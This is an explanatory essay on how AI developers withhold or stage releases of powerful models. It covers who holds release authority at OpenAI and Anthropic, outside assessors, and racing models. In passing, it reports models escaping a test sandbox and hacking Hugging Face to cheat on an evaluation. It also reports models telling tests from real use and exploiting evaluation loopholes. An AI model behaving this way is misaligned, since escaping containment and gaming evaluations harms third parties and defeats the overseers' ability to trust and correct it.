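# Holding back or staging the release of powerful capabilities when leaders want action

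## What it means to hold back or stage a release

An organisation that has built a powerful capability can withhold it, release it in stages, or release it to everyone at once. Withholding means that nobody outside the organisation gets access. In a staged release, the organisation admits more users or lifts restrictions in steps, deciding before each one whether to continue or stop. Governments have faced such choices over new weapons, health officials over vaccines, and engineers over launches. Developers of artificial intelligence have faced them at least since 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages.

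The decision to hold back or stage a release is partly technical and partly a matter of who works for whom. The people who know the dangers best, because they run the tests or inspect the parts, often report to someone who wants to go ahead, so even a correct warning may have no effect.

In AI, the technical side of holding back or staging a release depends largely on where the model's weights are kept. Weights are the very large set of numbers that make up a model and determine how it responds, and the developer produces them through training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and can change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new material. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests to them through an app or an API, an interface for other people's software, so that customers can use the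 model without getting a copy of the weights.

### The options between secrecy and publication

Developers can choose levels of access between "open" and "closed" AI, though public argument tends to ignore them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with seven. For a decision about holding back, six options matter: withholding, internal deployment only, access for vetted users, restricted general access, full access, and open weights. They differ in what the developer can still undo and what it can learn.

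A developer that withholds a model and leaves it idle keeps all its later options. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. While the model is withheld, the developer learns about it only from its own tests, which have become harder to trust because the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation. The developer also loses control of the model if someone steals the weights.

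Few developers that hold back a finished model leave it idle. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not outsiders also have access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reserves the term for systems that only the developer can use, and describes how such use can differ from what customers get. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may have permission to read the company's code, write new code and start training runs. The developer can switch the system off at any time, but that does not remove the code it has written or its influence on the next model. The company learns a good deal from internal use, mostly about how the model performs for known employees doing legitimate work. Outsiders learn almost nothing, because no customers or independent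 researchers can use the system and report problems.

A model can be withheld from release and still be heavily used inside the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected this to become more common. They argued that the strongest systems would appear first inside the companies, and that some might never leave, because automating AI research in private gives a lead over competitors. By November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models internal for safety reasons, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for an Axios report on the staff's concerns, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

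IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The claim serves the company's interest in selling its products, but an incident recounted in the same article supports it. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on an evaluation. This happened during testing, so withholding the models from release would not have protected Hugging Face.

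Giving access to vetted users is the smallest step in releasing a model outside the company. The developer checks who the users are and gives them accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the general idea to Shevlane, who called it structured access. The developer offers the capability through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. OpenAI took this approach in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and repairing security flaws, which it released first to a limited number of customers who test defences by attacking them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) lists the added controls, including stricter identity requirements and extra monitoring of high-risk requests. Vetted users can report in detail on what the model does well and badly, but their use is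 a poor guide to what a malicious stranger would try.

With restricted general access, anyone may use the model, but it refuses certain requests, and filters check its inputs and outputs. The same model can be offered at two levels of access at once, so asking only whether it was "released" is too coarse. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day in November 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes them as one underlying model. Fable is on general sale. Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and is available only to organisations that pass a verification programme or use it through a particular security product.

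Full access removes the special restrictions while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers may then be able to fine-tune the model through the API, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can override the safeguards even of a hosted model. The developer sees far more use than in any trial, including by people it would not have thought to invite, but it still sees little of what customers do with the answers.

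At each of these levels the developer can correct a fault for everyone at once, close a single account or withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the models just named, days after unveiling them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic did this to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using the models. About two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Withdrawing a model stops further use but cannot take back an attack program that someone has already written with its help.

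Once a developer has published a model's weights for download, it cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a corrected version. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting platforms can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. Safeguards give limited protection because training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Tse and colleagues add that the person who does harm need not have the skill to do this, since a competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for anyone to download.

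They conclude that an open model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of dangerous ability than a hosted one. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that openness is a mistake in general. Outside researchers can examine open weights in ways that no API allows, and may find flaws that the developer missed, even though the developer can no longer see how people use the model. If similar abilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, one more open model adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues accept this but warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

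A staged release can still end in open weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company whose staff wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, says it first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3, then widened access through an API, and published the weights last. This order makes sense because publishing the weights is irreversible, so it is best done when the developer knows most about the model.

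### Danger, authority and pressure

Arguments about release often treat whether a capability is dangerous, who has the right to decide on its release, and who is pressuring that person as a single question. Answering one of these may not settle the others.

Developers use tests and judgement to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Since 2023 many leading developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they require before release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. In the version METR examined, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people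 with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. These commitments are separate because a company can keep a model from the public while continuing to develop it.

Thresholds are less exact than they look. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk found in aviation or nuclear power. In 2025 several developers had to decide what to do about new models without knowing whether the models had crossed a threshold. They applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule it out.

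*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk evaluation as something that informs a deployment decision and leaves a range of release strategies open. Two companies can also decide differently about comparable models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) contrast Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company flagged for possible weapons risk and kept closed, with an updated version of R1 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which scored higher on general benchmarks and was released with open weights. The comparison is loose, as Özcan and colleagues partly concede, because general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, but it does show that capability alone does not determine what a company will do.

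Authority concerns who may approve or block a release. A safety team with advisory power can recommend against a release, but a superior can overrule it. Someone with a veto can stop a release even when the chief executive wants it. The two arrangements can look alike from outside for years, because the difference appears only when the adviser or veto holder disagrees with the chief executive.

Pressure is what other people do to influence the person who advises or decides. Pressure from above comes from someone with authority over that person's work, pay or post. It may be an order, or just a question about why the tests are taking so long. Outside pressure comes from those outside the chain of command, such as governments, customers, investors and rivals. A chief executive's board is above her, while an investor without a board seat is outside. Outside pressure can also lead to pressure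 from above. For example, a rival's launch puts outside pressure on the chief executive, and if she responds by telling the testers to finish by Friday, they face pressure from above.

The events of June 2026 show why it helps to distinguish the authority to decide on a release from pressure on whoever decides. O'Brien reports that OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Formally, the decision was still OpenAI's. The directive to Anthropic went further and took part of the decision away from the company.

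The government pressed for restraint in both cases, but pressure can go either way, and a person's rank or employer doesn't predict which side they will take. Leaders themselves may want to hold back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models, and two months later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a scornful write-up of the Axios story, quotes both. It is easier for a leader to call for industry-wide restraint, as they did, than to shelve his own product. Customers may push for release. Some security researchers complained that OpenAI's limits on its cyber tools left them worse off than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard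 USA. Staff may also want a release, if only because they have spent a year on the product. Yet in the same month as those complaints, employees of both companies told Axios that they feared their leaders would put profit before safety.

### Reading different kinds of evidence

Evidence on how people behave in these situations comes from several kinds of source, each limited in a different way. Written rules show what a company intended, or wanted to appear to intend, when it published them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments, and outsiders have little to check against. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score for openness about company practices fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, but it had also changed the indicators and added companies, which may explain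 some of the fall. Experiments show how individuals act, usually among strangers and for an hour or so, with no career at stake. Accident inquiries examine documents and testimony in depth, but they are held because something failed. They leave out launches that went well after a manager dismissed a warning, so they cannot show how often such warnings are right. Famous cases of restraint are skewed the other way, because people remember the refusals that later looked wise and forget the delays that achieved nothing. Anonymous insiders, like those who spoke to Axios, were worried enough to talk to a reporter, so their number is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

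## Who can say no under the companies' own rules

Appendix B of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), describes in one page who decides whether to release a dangerous model. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from different parts of the company, makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. Only the board of directors can reverse that decision.

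### A release decision at OpenAI

The procedure covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers major agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that only staff use, and large changes in access to an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing its weights. If it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, the advisory group decides, and this is one of the few questions on which its decision is final.

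OpenAI tests these models for dangerous ability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

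Staff run automated tests first and report the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. Before deciding, it can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could come about, what protections are in place, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

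The recommendation goes to the chief executive or his delegate, who makes the go/no-go decision and may accept the remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms that he can renew, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. He can let an inconvenient member's term expire instead of dismissing them. None of these arrangements was new in 2025. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an account of the first version of the framework, describes the same one-year terms and appointment by the chief executive.

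The chief executive can also decide without the group. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot block a release by withholding its advice. Without this rule, a committee that never finished its review would have an unintended veto, even in an emergency, when the company may need to act within hours. But safety reviewers often object to a release by asking for more time, and the rule lets the chief executive refuse that request by going ahead.

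The board has more power but is less directly involved in the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can look into the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". The rules do not require the board to review a release beforehand. A reversal after release could still cut off access to a hosted model, but would do little about weights already published.

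OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. They could therefore find out if the chief executive had overruled the group. OpenAI also commits to publishing its tests and its reasons for a major release, but it does not list the group's recommendation among the things it will disclose, so the public would learn that the group had been overruled only if someone told them.

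As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides whether to adopt them. He can therefore loosen the rules he is supposed to apply, unless the board objects.

### When a rival has gone first

One clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards because of what another company has done. It applies if OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival developed or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. OpenAI may then require less of itself in that area, on three conditions:

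- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's new framework divided safety experts, some of whom commended the company for publishing it at all. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The clause is slightly narrower than permission to copy a reckless rival, since it concerns the level of safeguards and still requires them.

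The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what is already available. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, strict refusals by OpenAI will inconvenience honest customers while attackers go elsewhere. That is reasonable, but the third condition is weaker than it looks because it compares OpenAI only with the rival in question. The least careful developer therefore sets the minimum standard for the others. If every company adopted the clause, all of them could lower their standards to just above that developer's, and each could still truthfully claim to be more careful than it.

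The first condition matters most, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. It would make that judgement just after a competitor had launched a strong product, when the people deciding had the most to lose by waiting. Outsiders can check the public acknowledgement most easily, but a rival's conduct can affect a decision without one. In any ordinary review, the advisory group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework does not require an announcement when it does so.

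### The rewrite of 2026 and the reviews at each stage

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the attack on Hugging Face by models under test and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version while holding back part of its training.

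Searches have turned up no published replacement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold, still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" for a related practice, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce this kind of documentation before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but it described full safety cases as an aspiration.

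The April 2025 framework was least detailed on the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It intended to halt further development until it had, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI may have satisfied the halting rule by setting them out there. The expected update is a separate question. OpenAI did not promise it, but a company that writes its standard for the most dangerous models after building one does so when a strict standard would be expensive.

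OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes further checks. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model has to pass a safety review to advance. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop it from reaching other systems. Before and during internal use, they test whether it behaves as intended and watch it closely. For external deployment, they add protection against misuse.

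The reviews create chances to say no well before a launch, which is useful because a model can do harm inside the company. They do less to change who can say no. Decisions to advance "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's committee. Appendix B is firmer, making the review of each deployment it covers part of the group's job.

### Anthropic and the other developers

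Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. As with OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, the reasoning is that a careful company gains little by stopping alone if less careful ones carry on. But OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has already built a dangerous model without comparable protections, whereas Anthropic can carry on if a competitor is close behind.

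Anthropic has divided decision-making authority differently from OpenAI. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of its policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they had decided. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can elect a majority of the directors. On paper, the officer had a share in the decision, which nobody below the chief executive has at OpenAI. The chief executive was the officer's boss, and the officer's power in practice would depend on what happened when they disagreed.

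| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Who appoints whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a covered model at OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Chief executive or delegate appoints the group's members and chair |
| Change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | As above |
| Deployment of a model near or over a threshold at Anthropic (rules of 2024 and 2025) | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board, as the company's governing body | Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board |

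Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks with capability thresholds, but these mainly cover what should follow from a test result. Google DeepMind's 2025 rules required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model at a critical level. Meta's February 2025 framework tied each outcome to a risk rating: release at moderate risk, no release at high risk, and a stop to development at critical risk. This gives the power to whoever assigns the rating. METR points out that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. A fixed score leaves less room for argument at launch than a panel's judgement does, but it moves the argument to the earlier choice of benchmark and pass mark.

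Most of the companies in METR's survey promise to halt under certain conditions, but these promises have no effect until someone with authority declares that the conditions have been met. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades what twelve such frameworks commit their companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It treats governance as a separate dimension from the analysis and treatment of risk, which is useful because a company could have excellent tests and still let one person decide how to act on the results.

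### The board's power in November 2023

OpenAI's board used a stronger power than reversing a release when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Within five days he had returned, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

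The directors had acted within their formal powers. They failed because the people whose work made the company valuable would not accept the decision and could work elsewhere. The board had also given the staff very little explanation, so it is hard to know whether a better-argued decision would have lasted.

The episode is an imperfect test of the veto in Appendix B, because the board did not present the dismissal as an attempt to stop a particular model, and holding back one product hurts employees much less than losing their chief executive. A reversal might well succeed even though the dismissal failed. Still, any director considering one now knows that a determined chief executive can appeal to staff and investors against the board. The first version of the framework, published the following month, put the board at the top of the hierarchy but could not give it the support it had lacked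 in November.

### What outsiders can add

After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four. Embedded assessors work inside a company temporarily but belong to another organisation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessment of its safety controls.

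Transluce, a non-profit research group, gives the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the intermediate text a model writes while working on a problem. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay the staff. It must approve each person and decides on any request for further access. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's.

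Transluce decides what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it may reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and this may matter more than the public report. The committee can review the chief executive's decisions, though only the full board can reverse them, and the report gives the committee evidence without relying on his staff's summary.

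The other three have different tasks. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Its assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a narrower job than it had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will be closer to a contractor than an inspector because it will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

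Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors have published support much of the criticism. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

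Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired went further, arguing that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The researchers have a grievance as well as inside knowledge. OpenAI said it fired them over improper sharing of information during outside work on safety, and thezvi fears that this will make other employees wary of talking to assessors. That seems likely whether or not the firings were justified.

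The first assessments also will not examine how OpenAI decides on releases. Thezvi notes that none of the four covers whether the company keeps to its own safety commitments. Only a follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, is to include information on how test results affect release decisions. Transluce's terms give it no power to stop a launch, and OpenAI describes outside assessments as "helping to inform" its decisions. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often give companies this time, for good reason, but it means the public may hear of a fault only after the company has acted on it or decided not to.

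California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act forbids developers to retaliate against employees who handle the most serious safety risks for telling the authorities or their superiors about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and describe how they use outside evaluators, but they need not commission an independent audit. A whistleblower can therefore alert the state's attorney general, but the Act gives neither employees nor auditors the power to block a release.

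The Act also makes a company's written rules more like a legal document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with this law and with European rules, covers harm on a much smaller scale than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI is not to deploy a model without further protection if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Material changes to the framework go to the board's committee for oversight, and OpenAI has to publish them with its reasons within 30 days. However, the document refers the reader back to Appendix B on who governs deployment. The law has made the rules easier to see and harder to change quietly, but the same person still makes the deployment decision.

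California is suing OpenAI. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth before safety. Those are allegations, but the state could use the lawsuit to obtain internal records that OpenAI would not have to show an assessor.

### Where practice departs from the text

A company can change who does its safety work without amending its rules, as a dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team shows. The first version of OpenAI's framework gave this team the technical work of evaluating and forecasting risks and compiling the results in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and had divided its work among existing teams. According to this report, as relayed by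 Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

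In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams take responsibility for separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether a preparedness team still exists in any useful sense. Constantin's original article made the more important point, that no single team now had a complete view, while OpenAI's answer implies that the head of safety does. The April 2025 framework allows either arrangement because it does not name the team that must compile the reports. But an advisory group that gets one combined assessment is in a different position from one that gets three, each from a manager with other work to deliver.

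The rules also depend on someone recognising a dangerous model in time. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A stricter veto would not have helped in that case, because nobody saw a reason to use it.

Written rules cannot show how the people who hold these powers behave when they disagree. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's framework whether the advisory group has ever opposed a launch, or whether its members soften their advice before it reaches the person who appoints them. If the group never objected, its formal recommendations would look the same whether the product teams were careful or its members had learned which objections are welcome.

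## Models of waiting, racing and advising a superior

Economists and philosophers have built simple models of decisions like these that use a few numbers to represent the danger, the reward and the people involved. The models show which assumption an argument depends on, so a reader can check whether it holds in an AI company. They cannot predict what a particular company will do.

### What a limited stage is worth

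Suppose a company has a finished model with a 0.9 probability of being harmless. Releasing it gains 100 if it is harmless and loses 600 if it is harmful. On average, immediate release is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30, which is better than the 0 from never releasing it.

Now suppose the company can begin with a limited stage that does no harm, loses 10 to delay and reveals the danger four times in five. A harmless model goes on to full release as before. A harmful one reaches full release only if the stage misses the danger, so the probability of fully releasing a harmful model is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Staging is therefore worth 90 − 0.02 × 600 − 10 = 68.

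The improvement comes entirely from the harmful models that the company now stops. The average loss is 60 without the stage and 12 with it, so staging is worthwhile as long as the loss from delay is less than 48. The gain of 100 does not affect this limit if the stage raises no false alarms, because the company gets it with or without the stage. If the stage mistakenly stopped one harmless model in ten, the company would give up 9 on average, and the limit would fall to 39.

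A leader's estimate of the loss from delay can by itself determine whether she stages a release. Suppose the chief executive expects a rival to launch next month and puts the loss at 60. Immediate release is still worth 30, but staging is now worth only 18, so she overrules the testers and releases immediately, even if she accepts all their figures. The testers are badly placed to dispute her estimate, since forecasting what customers and rivals will do is her job rather than theirs.

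Her estimate of the loss from delay also determines how accurate the testers have to be. If the loss is 10, staging is the better choice whenever the probability of harm is above about 2%, so the testers' estimate of 10% could be nearly five times too high without changing the right decision. If the loss is 40, the threshold is just over 8%, so persuading her that the probability is 8% rather than 10% would be enough to change the decision.

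In the example, the company bears the whole loss of 600. If people outside the company bore nine-tenths of it, a company that counted only its own losses would save 4.8 by staging the release and would not pay 10 to do so.

Staging has value only if the company learns something in time and acts on it. AI companies cannot count on learning it, because nobody knows whether a limited stage catches four dangers in five, and the share may be falling as models get better at telling tests from real use. The stage can also do harm itself, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The leader decides whether to act on a warning. If she would go ahead after half of all warnings, the stage saves 24 instead of 48, which is less than the 30 lost to the delay. Critics in such a company would be right to call the stage a waste of time, but the leader would be at fault for ignoring the warnings.

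### Rivals who may not wait

Holding back a capability is less attractive if someone else will release it anyway. In the standard theory, as described in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), waiting is more valuable the more damaging a mistake would be, but the prospect of coming second reduces that value. The paper models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and concludes that the risk of even an enormous catastrophe does not deter competitors from deploying early if it would strike all of them.

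Suppose in the example that a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model straight away, and that the harm is the same whether one company releases or both do. The company then faces the expected loss of 60 whatever it decides. Immediate release is still worth 30, while staging is worth 90 − 60 − 10 = 20. Raising the loss from 600 to 6,000 makes both options far worse, but immediate release is still better.

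This result holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless. If the company could share what it learned from the limited stage, and the rival might stop in response, staging would regain some of its value. A leader who wants to launch has little reason to explore that possibility.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

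A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also runs an extra risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero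 once μ is at least *en*.

They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ to 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
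| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams increase the danger in this table, but extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

More surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. The second-placed team could then overtake the leader by being more reckless, so the leader has to cut its own precautions until its rival no longer finds overtaking worth the risk. The leader's safety level ends up equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. A team that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. Anthropic's 2026 policy on pausing follows similar reasoning.

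The result depends on a trade-off between safety and speed, and on a prize that only the winner gets. The trade-off is partly real because testing takes weeks that a rival can use, but some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. A single prize poorly describes the present market, where several companies sell comparable AI systems and being second is still good business. Leaders who believe one company will soon pull ahead permanently may still behave as the model predicts.

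*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points to another assumption, that a disaster hurts all the firms equally. A company whose AI system caused a serious accident would probably face lawsuits and lose customers before its rivals did, so it has more reason to be careful than firms in the model do.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a competitor's own interest. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper argues that these supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a leader who justifies racing by citing a rival's speed may be partly responsible for that speed.

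### The most optimistic company decides

Dangerous releases can happen even without greed or rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each member estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Even if most members correctly judge that the action would be harmful, it still happens if one of them mistakenly estimates its value as positive.

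Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single decision-maker then wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four decision-makers, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The group acts too often even though none of its members is biased, because the member with the highest estimate determines whether it acts, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

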